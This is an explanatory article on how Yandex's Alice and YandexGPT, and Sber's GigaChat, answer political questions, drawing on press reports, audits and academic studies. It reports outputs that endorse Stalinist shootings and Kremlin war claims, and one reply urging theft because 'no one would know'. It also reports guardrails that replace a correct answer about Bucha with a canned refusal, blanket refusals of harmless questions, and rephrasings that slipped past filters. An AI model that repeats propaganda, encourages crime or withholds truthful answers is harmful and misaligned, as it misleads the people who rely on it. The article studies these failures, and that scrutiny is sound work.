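# Yandex's Alice and YandexGPT: how Russia's AI assistant answers political questions

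## What is Alice, and why did it endorse Stalin soon after its launch?

Alice (Алиса, or Alisa, in Russian) is the virtual assistant of Yandex, the company behind Russia's best-known search engine, whose Dutch parent sold the Russian business to local investors in 2024. People can speak or type to Alice. It runs in Yandex's search app, browser and navigation app, on televisions, and on the Yandex Station, a line of smart speakers launched in 2018. It sets alarms, plays music and answers questions, including questions about Stalin, the war in Ukraine and Vladimir Putin. An assistant that gets a political question may decline to answer, may answer but leave out important facts, or may repeat the state's account as if it were settled. These behaviours have different causes, but people often confuse them.

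A language model from the same family also writes the quick answers at the top of Yandex's search results. According to *Как использовать открытую ИИ-модель «Яндекса» для своих задач* (Залавская, 2026), a guide in the technology magazine Computerra, the model was answering questions from 49 million users in September 2026. That figure counts search users and doesn't measure how many people talk to Alice.

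Yandex released a test version of Alice in May 2017 and officially launched it on 10 October for phones and, in beta, for Windows. Putin saw a demonstration at the company's headquarters that September. Mikhail Parakhin, Yandex's chief technology officer, told him that nobody had programmed the answers in advance and that Alice could answer the same question in different ways, according to Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa*.

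### How the first Alice made conversation

Voice assistants of that period mostly ran on scenarios. Programmers guessed what people would ask for, such as the weather or a route, and wrote a script for each request that would recognise it, pick out details such as the city and day, fetch the answer and read it aloud. A question that fitted no script went to a web search or got an apology. Alice had scripts too. When Yandex (2017) described it in the launch release as "not restricted to a set of predefined scenarios", this meant only that Alice could keep chatting when no script applied.

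Alice's chat came from a separate component, a "chit-chat" engine built on a neural network, which Yandex described in a blog post at the launch as a recent addition. Yandex trained it first on Russian classics, including Tolstoy and Dostoevsky, and then on ordinary text from the internet. Such a network can either compose a reply word by word or search a large stock of existing lines for the one that best fits the user's message. Yandex did not specify in its launch announcements which method Alice used. The difference matters little to where Alice's opinions came from, because both methods draw on text written by strangers on the internet.

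Yandex's staff wrote part of Alice, and worked with the journalist Vladimir Guriev to give it the character of a young and rather ironic woman. Global Voices noted that the company had not explained how the app worked when the first odd answers began to circulate. Outsiders therefore could not tell the editors' lines from the neural network's, and can only infer which of the two produced the answer in any single screenshot from 2017.

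Yandex did expect trouble. Misha Bilenko, its head of machine intelligence and research, said in an interview the day after the launch that his team had blacklisted certain terms and phrases and tried to filter replies before users saw them (*The Yandex Chatbot*, Chatbots Magazine, 2017). He said users could flag whatever the filter missed, and the system would learn to avoid it. But a blacklist can miss an appalling reply if it contains no blacklisted terms.

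### The answers of October 2017

About two weeks after the launch, a Facebook user named Darya Chermoshanskaya posted conversations with Alice about the Stalinist terror, shootings, suicide, relationships with children and *domostroy*, the old Russian code of household order. The Telegraph's *Russian AI chatbot found supporting Stalin and violence two weeks after launch* (2017) translated a portion. Alice replied positively to questions about the Soviet Union of the 1930s. It said that "enemies of the people", the label Stalin's police gave their victims, were "in the whole country" and must be shot.

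*Russian Voice Assistant Alice Goes Rogue*, an article on the trade site Voicebot, reports that in other conversations Alice said people should put up with domestic violence and oppose gay marriage. Global Voices reproduced a lighter exchange from Twitter, in which a user told Alice that he wanted a new iPhone but had no money. Alice suggested stealing one, and when he objected that this was a crime, it replied that no one would know.

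Yandex did not dispute any of this in its public statement. It said it had tested and filtered Alice's replies for many months, conceded that "in a few cases among its widespread use, Alice has offended users", and promised to watch social and traditional media and correct the assistant where necessary.

There is less evidence than the amount of coverage suggests. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures of AI systems, lists five press reports in its record *Russian Chatbot Supports Stalin and Violence*. One of them, the Bilenko interview, came out before the scandal, and the Voicebot article takes its example from The Telegraph. The remaining evidence is a few screenshots that users picked because they were shocking. Nobody counted how often Alice said such things, or how many harmless replies came before each bad one.

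Other answers from the same weeks, all collected by Global Voices, point in different directions. Asked when Putin would leave, Alice said "Never, obviously", which could be loyalty or a joke at his expense. Asked whether Russia would be free, a question that echoes a slogan from opposition protests, it said that it wanted to believe so. It said it viewed America positively and Russia neutrally. When the independent television channel Dozhd asked who Crimea belonged to, Alice answered "It's yours". On football, it said it loved CSKA Moscow, then answered a question about Spartak, another Moscow club, with a rallying cry of Zenit Saint Petersburg fans. When the business outlet RBC asked about *Matilda*, a controversial film that had not yet come out, Alice declined to give an opinion.

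### The answers about Putin in 2018

Alice's next embarrassing answers were critical of Putin. EWDN's *After praising stalinism, Yandex’s AI assistant takes on Putin* reports that when a Twitter user, Maxim Khmokolov, asked Alice why Putin lies, it replied that Putin knew no other way, that lying was a habit with him, and that he had become president by accident. Asked why Putin is a thief, it answered that he was rumoured to have at least $300 billion, "but nobody knows for sure, of course".

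On 6 August 2018, Alice abruptly stopped answering questions about Putin. Instead, it suggested discussing something else or looking up the answer on Yandex. These refusals were apparently fixed sentences written in advance. EWDN connects the change with Yandex's practice of removing replies that users had flagged, and reports no request from officials.

Almost certainly, no one at Yandex intended these political views. An assistant with an official line would not praise the terror of the 1930s and then, the next season, call the sitting president a habitual liar, and it would be unlikely to speak more warmly of America than of Russia. Text from the internet explains the mixture much better, since people online hold all of these opinions. The wording of the questions also matters. "Why is Putin a thief?" already contains the accusation, and a system that looks for the most fitting reply will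 tend to accept the premise. The AI Incident Database classes the 2017 case as a failure of "specification", meaning that the behaviour did not match what the designers wanted. That is a reasonable reading, but it rests on the same press reports and adds no new evidence.

The Voicebot article offers a slightly different explanation, that assistants pick up opinions from the people who talk to them. It compares Alice with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users turned into a troll within a day in 2016. This explanation is less convincing for Alice, because Yandex described training on large collections of text, and Bilenko mentioned user feedback only as a way of teaching the assistant what to avoid.

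In August 2018, Alice stopped discussing Putin. Somebody at Yandex very probably decided on this, because training data does not make a system stop discussing one politician overnight. They chose to have Alice say nothing about him rather than praise him.

*How Human Communication Influences Virtual Personal Assistants* (2021), by Daria Bylieva of a technical university in Saint Petersburg, suggests that this was part of a longer drift. The study compared Alice's answers to tricky questions between 2017 and 2020. Over those years Alice became better at answering correctly and at avoiding problematic topics, including ones that might offend the user. It grew more "modest", in Bylieva's word, and less gender-oriented. It hesitated to state its own opinions, joked less freely, and began to make excuses and promise to improve. The comparison shows that Alice was avoiding awkward questions well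 before it ran on a large language model. It cannot show why Yandex made these changes, though the company had enough commercial reason to make them after Alice's rudeness had twice been in the news.

### From YandexGPT to Alice AI

Since 2023 Yandex has replaced the machinery behind Alice several times, so the date of any test matters.

| Date | Model | Place in Alice |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | YandexGPT | An optional mode for writing and brainstorming |
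| September 2023 | YandexGPT 2 | Second generation of the model |
| April 2024 | YandexGPT 3 | Runs the whole assistant |
| October 2024 | YandexGPT 4 | Pro and Lite versions, which Yandex offered to businesses through its cloud |
| February 2025 | YandexGPT 5 | The Pro version goes into the Alice Pro chat |
| August 2025 | YandexGPT 5.1 Pro | In use in the Alice chat |
| October 2025 | Alice AI LLM | New name for both the assistant and the models |
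| June 2026 | Updated Alice AI models | New language, search and multimodal models in the chat |

The first YandexGPT was an add-on to Alice that users had to activate by saying "Alice, let's get creative!" Yandex warned that it made factual errors and did not use earlier replies in a conversation. Yandex made a larger change in April 2024, when it put YandexGPT 3 into Alice and called the result the world's first virtual assistant "fully powered by a large language model". In principle, Alice's odd remarks in 2017 and its answers in 2024 come from different systems with the same name and voice.

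Yandex introduced Alice AI at a conference on 28 October 2025 and, in *Alice, what's new?* (2025), presents it as a universal neural network for almost any task in a chat. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report by Yandex's Alice AI team, the company built this version's language model, Alice AI LLM, from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex took that model's weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, and trained them further on several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with an emphasis on Russian. By contrast, the report says, Yandex trained a newer and smaller model from scratch, as part of the same effort that produced the Alice AI Foundation LLM of September 2026.

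Alibaba chose the text for the first and largest part of the training, so its engineers' decisions about what to include or leave out had already shaped the model when Yandex began. A strange political answer from Alice AI, about a foreign war for example, could in principle stem from Alibaba's choices as well as Yandex's. But Yandex's several trillion additional tokens are a lot of further training, and it is unclear how much of the original model's outlook survived.

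The June 2026 update also complicates testing. CNews' *Большое обновление «Алисы AI»* (2026) reports that Alice now adapts to the user's style of conversation and remembers facts the user mentioned in earlier chats. In September Yandex added automatic model selection based on the difficulty of the request. Two people who ask Alice the same question on the same day may therefore get answers from different models, or answers influenced by their chat histories.

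### Where a developer can shape or block an answer

Yandex, or any developer, can influence what a chatbot says at several stages. The first is the training data. For YandexGPT, the company used its search technology to pick out the most useful of billions of documents, and a model cannot easily supply facts that its training texts left out. The second is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of good answers. Yandex used hundreds of thousands of these in 2023, and a team of "AI trainers" helped prepare them. If the examples politely decline to discuss a president, the model will learn to do the same in its own words, producing a generated refusal. In 2025 Yandex published a small model, YandexGPT 5 Lite, in two forms. Only the fine-tuned one has "basic ethical settings", which businesses can adapt, according to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025). A developer can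 also give the model hidden instructions with every conversation, for example to stay neutral about politicians, and can change them in minutes without any training. The last stage is guardrails, separate filters that check the question or the finished answer and can block or replace it. The blacklists of 2017 were an early form of guardrail. A guardrail typically produces a canned refusal, the same sentence every time, so it is the easiest of these interventions to recognise from outside. Missing facts are much harder to trace, because data, fine-tuning and hidden instructions can all cause them.

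Since October 2026, Alice may also fail to answer because of drone damage to Yandex's data centres. Ukrainian drones reached three of them, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, between 8 and 11 October, according to Meduza's *Alice is still chugging along* (2026), a collection of readers' letters about the outage. The Moscow Times' *Атаки дронов на дата-центры «Яндекса» вызвали сбои в работе Алисы* (2026) reported disruption to Alice after the first two strikes. Yandex confirmed that some chat functions were unavailable and that replies might be slow, according to Миронов's report for the state broadcaster, *Яндекс" сообщил о недоступности части функций "Алисы AI* (2026). A month later, people were still complaining, some of them that Alice would tell them the weather but would not respond to other questions. Complaints on the outage tracker DownDetector had risen about fivefold in two weeks,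 according to InternetUA's *Росіяни скаржаться, що «Аліса» стала «тупішою» після українських ударів по дата-центрах «Яндекса»* (2026). Anyone who tests Alice on politics now has to ask neutral questions as well, to avoid mistaking a technical fault for censorship.

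## What does Alice say about the war in Ukraine?

In the fullest test so far, Alice mostly repeated the Kremlin's account of the war when asked in Russian and mostly declined to answer when asked in English.

### The Policy Genome audit

Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian policy analyst Ihor Samokhodskyi, published this audit in January 2026 with European Union funding. Samokhodskyi put seven questions to six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, the Chinese DeepSeek, and Alice. He asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, for a total of 126 answers. Two independent evaluators scored them, according to Res Publica's *Yandex*, a reprint of an article from EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project against Russian disinformation.

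The questions in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) were about well-known claims from Russian propaganda. They included who provoked the war, whether Ukraine had secret bioweapon laboratories, who shot down the airliner MH17 with a missile over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and whether Ukraine had staged the massacre in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops left many dead civilians behind when they retreated in spring 2022. Samokhodskyi relies on the European Court of Human Rights, United Nations investigations and independent journalism for the central fact that Russia is the aggressor.

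| Chatbot | In Russian | In English | In Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Endorsed the Kremlin's account in 6 of 7 answers; no refusals | Refused 6 of 7 questions | Mostly refusals or the Kremlin's account |
| DeepSeek | Endorsed the Kremlin's account in 2 of 7; misleading facts in 1 | Accurate | Accurate |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | No endorsements | No endorsements | No endorsements |

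In Russian, Alice said that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing, that the Bucha massacre was staged and that Nazis ran the government in Kyiv, according to Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent. In Ukrainian, it either refused to answer or gave pro-Kremlin answers in most cases, according to Nilsson-Julien's (2026) *Russia's war in Ukraine*, a Euronews article that does not specify how many responses were of each kind.

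DeepSeek's answers also changed with the language, though much less. In Russian, it called Ukraine's 2014 Maidan revolution a "coup" and described the invasion as a "special military operation" for "denazification". Samokhodskyi calls its English and Ukrainian answers entirely accurate, while Nilsson-Julien says most were fully or partly accurate.

The four Western chatbots answered accurately in 86 to 95% of cases, and ChatGPT did best. Their weakness was false balance, Samokhodskyi's term for presenting an established fact as one opinion among several, which he found in 5 to 19% of their answers. Grok, for instance, said that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". These percentages fit 21 answers per chatbot, with 18 to 20 accurate and one to four falsely balanced. The two categories must overlap, since the chatbot with 19% of its answers falsely balanced also had at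 least 86% accurate. Some of the scoring is also debatable, because asking who "provoked" a conflict invites a discussion of motives in a way that asking who "started" it does not.

### How much seven questions can show

With only seven questions per language, each answer is worth 14 percentage points. If the evaluators had judged one of Alice's Russian answers differently, the 86% figure would have been 71% or 100%.

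Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account six times out of seven, but seven trials are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If Alice endorses it with a fixed probability *p* each time, the exact 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 42% to 99.6%. At the lower end, six or more endorsements in seven would occur only one time in forty, so *p* solves 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷ = 0.025. At the upper end, six or fewer would be equally rare, so *p* solves 1 − *p*⁷ = 0.025. The same calculation for DeepSeek's two out of seven gives an interval from about 4% to 71%.

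Even this is generous, because the calculation assumes a random sample of the questions people ask about the war. Samokhodskyi chose these questions because Russia spreads false claims on their subjects. That is a sensible way to look for propaganda, but it means the 86%, which comes from seven hard cases, can't be read as the share of all Alice's answers about the war that follow the official line.

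The evidence for a difference between languages is stronger. Alice refused six of the questions in English and none in Russian. If language made no difference and each of the six were equally likely to go either way, all six would go in the same direction only one time in 32. That is decent evidence for so small a test, though it doesn't show the cause. Samokhodskyi's methodology page for the project, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, states that the goal is to evaluate accountability and bias, "not to prove intent or infer causality". In his opinion piece, he goes much further and calls Alice an information weapon.

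### The overwritten answer on Bucha

When Samokhodskyi asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it began with a correct answer, but a refusal replaced the text moments later. Res Publica quotes the initial answer as "No, there is no convincing evidence that Ukraine organized mass killings in Bucha". A fuller version in Res Publica's *Censored AI*, a reprint of a Ukrainian advocacy article, adds that testimonies and investigations point to the Russian military. Samokhodskyi's screen recording served as a demonstration at Policy Genome's online event *Auditing AI in Conflict*.

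Alice refused with the words «Есть темы, в которых я могу ошибиться. Лучше промолчу» (roughly, "There are topics I can get wrong. I'd better keep quiet"). The same wording appears in a later test, so this is almost certainly a canned refusal.

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a guardrail takes a moment to run, the user may see a sentence or two before the guardrail removes them. The recording fits this very well. If the model itself had been refusing, it wouldn't have written a correct answer first, so a separate component must have replaced the text. That component probably checked the answer, but it could have checked the question and finished late. An outside observer can't tell which happened. Samokhodskyi writes in one article that Alice overwrites the truth before showing it to users. This isn't quite right, because he could record the answer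 only if it appeared on the screen.

Samokhodskyi concludes that the system "knows the truth" and that its makers programmed it to hide it. This is fair for the English answer, if "knows" means only that the model could produce the correct answer. The argument is much harder to extend to the Russian answers, because the model itself wrote the claim that Ukraine staged the massacre, and the guardrail didn't block it. A filter can replace a sentence with a fixed one, but it doesn't compose a claim like that.

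A filter that blocked all questions about Bucha in every language would have blocked the Russian question too. Perhaps Yandex set the filter differently for different languages. Or perhaps the filter screens the answers, blocking statements that could get the company into trouble in Russia while allowing the official version. Only the second kind of filter would enforce the state's account, and one recording isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

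### Why the Russian answers may follow the state's account

Training data is the most obvious possible explanation. In discussing Russian claims about Ukrainian statehood, *Friend or Foe?*, a 2026 study of how freely downloadable models handle Russian disinformation, says that the training texts in Russian, Ukrainian and English probably represent the history differently. If a model's training texts about the war came mostly from Russian websites, they would repeat the Kremlin's version very often.

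Similar effects occur in products with no connection to Russia. In *The Language You Ask In* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT 5.2 to analyse a statement that Ukrainian civil society groups had addressed to the newly elected president Volodymyr Zelensky in 2019, using prompts with the same meaning in Russian and Ukrainian. In Russian, the model described the signatories as a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision". The test covered one document and one model, but it shows that the prompt's language can change a political judgement without any Russian company having arranged it.

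But language alone can hardly explain Alice's result. Samokhodskyi asked the four Western chatbots the same questions in Russian and got no endorsements, while DeepSeek produced two. Developers can evidently counteract most of the Russian-language internet's effect on a model, fail to counteract it, or add to it. Yandex's training texts, fine-tuning or hidden instructions could each have favoured the official version, but the audit doesn't show which did.

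Web search can also skew Alice's answers, because an assistant that looks up pages before it answers tends to repeat what it finds. Yandex's search results on the war were skewed long before Alice ran on a large model. According to Res Publica, a Yandex search for Bucha two months after the invasion returned only scenic views of the town. The same article cites a 2022 study which found that Yandex was more likely than Google or Bing to return false claims about American biolabs in Ukraine, the subject of one of Samokhodskyi's questions.

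### The Russia Matters test

On 21 July 2026, staff at Russia Matters, a Harvard project on US-Russia relations, asked five chatbots nine questions in English about the war. They tested Alice, Claude, DeepSeek, the French Mistral and the Ukrainian Lapathoniia, using free accounts, and finished in under two hours. Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) prints every answer, so readers can judge the answers themselves.

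Alice answered six of the nine questions. Asked whether the conflict was a war or a special military operation, it said it was a war, whatever Russia called it. It added that international legal analysis had characterised Russia's use of force as an act of aggression. It dated the war to 2022, but used the softer phrase "large-scale military operation" for the invasion. Asked who was winning, it described a stalemate. It said Russia had gained about 15 square miles in four weeks by one count and Ukraine about 19 in thirty days by another, and that Ukrainian strikes had reportedly disrupted 20 to 40% of Russia's oil refining.

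Alice said that a military victory was unlikely and that a settlement would need compromises on territory and security guarantees. It named Putin and Zelensky as the people who would have to agree. Its list of countries that benefit from the war included the United States, EU states, China and even Ukraine, but not Russia. Only Mistral's list included Russia, so the omission was not unique to Alice.

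The three questions Alice refused to answer were about blame: who started the war, who is responsible for starting it, and who is responsible for continuing it. Each time it gave the sentence about keeping quiet. Russia Matters quotes the first refusal in the original Russian and the other two in English. All the other chatbots blamed Russia or Putin for starting the war.

After the first refusal, the testers told Alice to answer in English. It replied "Russia" instead of translating its refusal. The filter may check each message separately. Neither "in English" nor the name of a country is sensitive by itself, but the model could still see the earlier question and answer it. If so, the filter is fairly easy to get around by accident. But the testers reported this for only one question, and repeating the original wording might have worked as well.

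### How the two tests fit together

The audit and the July 2026 test by Russia Matters agree more than their headline figures suggest, although Alice looks far more candid in the July test. In both, Alice declined to answer questions in English about guilt. Russia Matters asked nothing in Russian, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the audit's most serious finding.

Alice refused six of seven English questions in the audit but only three of nine in July. The subjects of the questions probably account for much of the gap.

 

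Nearly all the audit's questions asked Alice to judge a specific accusation, such as that a massacre was staged or that a genocide took place. Only three of the nine July questions were about blame, and Alice refused to answer them. The other six asked when the war began, who was winning, who benefited, whether to call it a war, how it could end, and who could end it.

The model had also changed between the two tests. The audit dates from before January, and Samokhodskyi may have questioned Alice before or after the switch to Alice AI in October 2025. CNews reported a further update in June 2026, less than four weeks before the July test. Yet Alice apparently gave the same canned refusal in both tests, which suggests that Yandex kept at least part of the guardrail when it replaced the model.

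Alice's answer in July clearly drew on web search. Its figures for the front ran up to 14 July, a week before the test, which is too recent to have come from training. It credited them to DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the fighting, and The Economist. The English question had evidently led it to Ukrainian and British sources. The same question in Russian might well have led it to Russian ones, but neither test compared the two languages.

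Chance can also affect the results, because chatbots pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. *Stochastic lies*, a 2024 study of Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat, dealt with this by entering each of 28 prompts about Russian disinformation four times per chatbot. It reports substantial variation in the output, and more than a quarter of the responses fell short of a baseline set by three experts. The Policy Genome audit did not repeat its questions, since six chatbots, seven questions and three languages account for all 126 answers. Russia Matters also reports one round of questions. If Alice refused questions about blame half the time, it would still refuse three out of three in one test out of eight by chance.

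### Earlier tests in Russian

Alice's Russian-language answers about the war seem to have been fairly new. In 2024, officials complained that Alice would not discuss Bucha or Donbas, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). In January 2025, journalists at the independent outlet Holod asked YandexGPT in Russian who had started the war. It replied that many websites had information on the topic and pointed them to Yandex's search, according to Meduza's *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025). It gave the same reply when they asked how the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died.

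By that June, Meduza (2025) found Yandex's model less evasive on Ruwiki, a censored Russian alternative to Wikipedia. The model no longer asked users to change the topic when they asked "inconvenient" questions, though its answers were vague. The audit found no refusals in Russian, which would be a further step away from evasion. However, the products and questions differed, so this trend is only a plausible reading.

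Older generalisations about Russian and Chinese models may no longer fully hold. In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) writes that Russian models often refuse sensitive questions, while Chinese ones repeat official narratives more directly. He calls the evidence partial and relies on a January 2025 Meduza article for this contrast. The Policy Genome audit found the opposite, at least in Russian, where Alice refused no questions and endorsed the official account three times as often as DeepSeek.

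No one appears to have repeated the audit's Russian-language test of Alice. An August 2026 article in Res Publica quotes a Russian answer about a "coup d'état in 2014", but presents it alongside the audit's figures and describes no new test. The closest thing to a check is a Ghent University study, which found that YandexGPT refused to answer more often in Russian than in foreign languages. Samokhodskyi saw the opposite pattern in Alice.

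## How do YandexGPT and GigaChat treat Putin and other politicians, compared with foreign chatbots?

YandexGPT and GigaChat refuse to discuss politicians far more often than foreign models do. In the largest test so far, from December 2024, YandexGPT refused 27% of requests in Russian, and GigaChat, made by the state-owned bank Sber, refused 33.5%. No foreign model in that test refused more than 3.4% in Russian.

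### How the Ghent study worked

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team based at Ghent University in Belgium, examnes how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia responded to "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 political figures. Most of the answers came from a dataset built for *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), which compared the models' moral judgements of famous people.

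The 2,371 people are politicians, diplomats, military personnel, activists and political scientists. All were born after 1850, lived past 1920 and have a Wikipedia article in each of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The study sent the request to GigaChat in two of these languages, to YandexGPT in four and to most of the foreign models in all six. Across 66 combinations of model and language, it collected 156,486 answers (66 × 2,371).

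A separate language model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia article. It marked 8.8% of the answers as hallucinations, meaning they didn't match the person, and 3.3% as refusals. Replies that only pointed the user to another source counted as refusals, which matters for YandexGPT because one of its standard replies sends people to Yandex's search.

The study separates three kinds of refusal. In an error refusal, the service returns an error instead of an answer. The researchers counted a refusal as canned if the same text came back for many different people, and any other refusal as generated. They attribute errors and canned refusals to guardrails, and generated refusals to fine-tuning, but the distinction between canned and generated refusals is imprecise. If a developer had prepared dozens of versions of a refusal, each might appear too rarely to count as canned, and the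 study would classify them all as generated.

### Refusals by language and birthplace

The table gives the refusal rates of seven of the models, as a percentage of requests. The birthplace columns combine all the languages in which each model answered.

| Model | In English | In Russian | Russian-born figures | Chinese-born figures | US-born figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | 7.5 | 33.5 | 38.1 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
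| YandexGPT | 11.6–14.6 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 21.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemini, default filters | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Claude | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The two Russian models gave 9% of the answers in the study but about 56% of the refusals, a share calculated from the study's published rates.

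YandexGPT and GigaChat both refused most often in Russian. GigaChat refused far more often in Russian than in other languages, and almost all of its refusals were canned. The pattern for YandexGPT is less clear, because it refused nearly as often in Spanish (26.1%) as in Russian. Most of its Spanish refusals were canned, while in Russian 23.0% of all answers were generated refusals and only 4.0% were canned. Buyl and colleagues list only English and Russian as languages that YandexGPT supports, so the Spanish figure may come from a filter that worked poorly in Spanish and have little to do with politics.

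Both also refused most often about people born in Russia. YandexGPT's overall refusal rate was only slightly higher for requests about Russian-born figures (30.5%) than for those about people from Asian countries other than China (28.2%). The gap was wider for canned refusals, which it gave to 23.4% of requests about Russian-born figures, against 16.9% for the next-highest region. Its rate of generated refusals was 7.2% for Russian-born figures, lower than for any other region except the United States.

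That pattern helps with one of the study's main problems, which is that some refusals reflect only a lack of information. Noels and colleagues note that the evaluator sometimes marked an answer as a refusal when the model had only replied that it had no information about the person. A Russian model should have more information about Russian politicians than about African or Latin American ones, and the low rate of generated refusals fits this. A lack of information can't easily explain why the canned refusals were concentrated on the people YandexGPT presumably had the most information about.

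The filter also covered at least one foreigner. When the researchers asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former American president, YandexGPT gave its standard reply pointing to Yandex's search.

Birthplace is also a rough proxy for politics. The Russian-born group includes both officials and opponents of the government, and it would exclude Stalin, who was born in Georgia. The published averages give no separate figure for Putin.

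### What the study can say about Alice

Buyl and colleagues tested the smaller model YandexGPT 4 Lite through Yandex's cloud service between 9 and 12 December 2024. They did not test the Alice app, which could have had different guardrails and hidden instructions even when it ran on a related model.

This may explain why the study seems to contradict the Policy Genome audit, in which Alice refused English questions about the war but no Russian ones. The two tests also took place about a year apart and used different products. The prompts differed too, since a request to describe a person contains no accusation for the model to confirm or deny. The canned reply had changed from the suggestion to look at other sites to the sentence about keeping quiet, so Yandex had evidently altered at least part of its filtering between the tests.

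Some press summaries blur these differences. Res Publica cites the Ghent study right after describing Alice's refusals about the war, saying the study found the highest level of political censorship "in the world" in the two Russian models. The study covered 14 models and included no questions about the war. The two Russian models had the highest refusal rates of the 14, but that ranking doesn't hold for facts missing from their answers.

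### What the models left out

Noels and colleagues used agreement among the models as their standard for measuring soft censorship. They had a separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check each description for statements that the person had committed or fought against certain international crimes, such as genocide or corruption. It did the same for human rights and the UN's development goals. Leaving out a point counted as soft censorship if at least 80% of the models that described the person mentioned it.

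In the English answers about crimes, at least 80% of the models agreed on an accusation against each of 47 Russian-born figures. YandexGPT omitted such an accusation for one of them, GigaChat for four and GPT-4o for eleven. By this measure, the two Russian models were no more likely than American ones to omit accusations against Russians.

But the measure favors models that refuse to answer. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 47, so the total apparently includes people the model refused to describe. If so, a model that declines to describe a war criminal scores as well as one that lists his crimes.

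The 80% rule can also miss omissions. When all 14 models describe someone, at least 12 must mention a crime for its omission to count, so if three models leave out the same crime, none of them is marked down for it. Nine of the 14 models came from Western companies (counting Israel's Jamba, and Gemini twice), so the standard mostly reflects what Western models mention. The researchers warn that this may overstate omissions by the other models.

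In the study, YandexGPT, Claude and the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan had higher omission rates across all measures. These three also wrote the shortest answers. YandexGPT averaged about 1,155 tokens and Claude 1,011, compared with 2,357 for GigaChat and 2,884 for DeepSeek. Shorter biographies leave out more information of every kind, so much of YandexGPT's apparent soft censorship could just be brevity.

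A model can also slant an answer without leaving anything out. To test for this, Buyl and colleagues asked each model to describe a person, then showed it that description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. As a group, the Russian models, including a smaller one called Vikhr, were relatively favourable towards anti-imperialists and Marxists. They also relatively favoured both people tagged as friendly to the United States and people tagged as hostile to it, a result Buyl and colleagues call somewhat contradictory. Prompting in Russian also made answers more critical of the West, averaged over models from all countries.

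### How the two Russian systems refuse

In January 2025, the independent outlets Holod and Meduza ran small tests that show what the refusals looked like to users. Meduza calls the tests "by no means scientific". YandexGPT sent Holod's journalists to Yandex's search, and Meduza put similar questions to GigaChat.

GigaChat would not say what happened on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also declined to say which side should make concessions, how Navalny had died or what kind of political regime Russia has. Each time it replied that it had no opinions of its own and that discussion of certain topics was "temporarily restricted". When Meduza asked about Navalny again, GigaChat said it needed a pause and suggested trying again in an hour. DeepSeek, asked in Russian about Russia's political regime, said that people often describe it as authoritarian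 or hybrid.

GigaChat was nearly as careful about China. It refused to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Meduza then described the famous photo of a man in front of tanks in Beijing, without naming the square or the year, and GigaChat gave a full answer about the army's violence and the civilian deaths. It refused again when asked how many people had died. It also refused to compare Xi Jinping with Winnie the Pooh, but it set out both sides' positions on Taiwan.

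In the photo example, GigaChat's answer named Tiananmen Square and described the killings, and nothing blocked it, so the filter probably looked mainly for sensitive words in the question. Alice's later filter, by contrast, removed an answer about Bucha that was already on the screen.

In 2023, both systems declined even a harmless question about Russian AI research. A crude filter could easily cause this if it was triggered by the word "Russia" next to almost anything official.

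GigaChat's underlying model seems to refuse fewer questions than Sber's service does. *Iva's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick check of GigaChat 3, a later version whose weights Sber has published. Iva asked 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine. The model refused two in English and three in Russian, and three of the Russian answers had a pro-Russian bias. Iva ran the model independently, without the filters of Sber's service, which may explain why there were so few refusals, though the version and the questions also differed from those in the earlier tests. Anthropic's Claude wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the counts are rough.

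Iva also asked Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B 21 questions about China, and 19 of the answers favoured the Chinese Communist Party, in both English and Chinese. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a version of the model Yandex used to build Alice AI LLM. Asking Alice the same questions could show how much of that bias remains after Yandex's further training.

### GigaChat's media recommendations in August 2025

GigaChat is also an example of how quickly a developer can change a political answer. According to Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’*, the pro-war blogger Ivan Dymov asked GigaChat in August 2025 for objective, independent media in Russian. It listed several outlets that the authorities had labelled "foreign agents" or banned as "undesirable organisations", including Meduza. When Konstantin Pridybaylo of the state broadcaster RT asked for bloggers to follow, its suggestions included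 Navalny, who had already died, and the exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky. This was awkward for Sber because GigaChat was built into Max, the messaging app the government was promoting as a national service.

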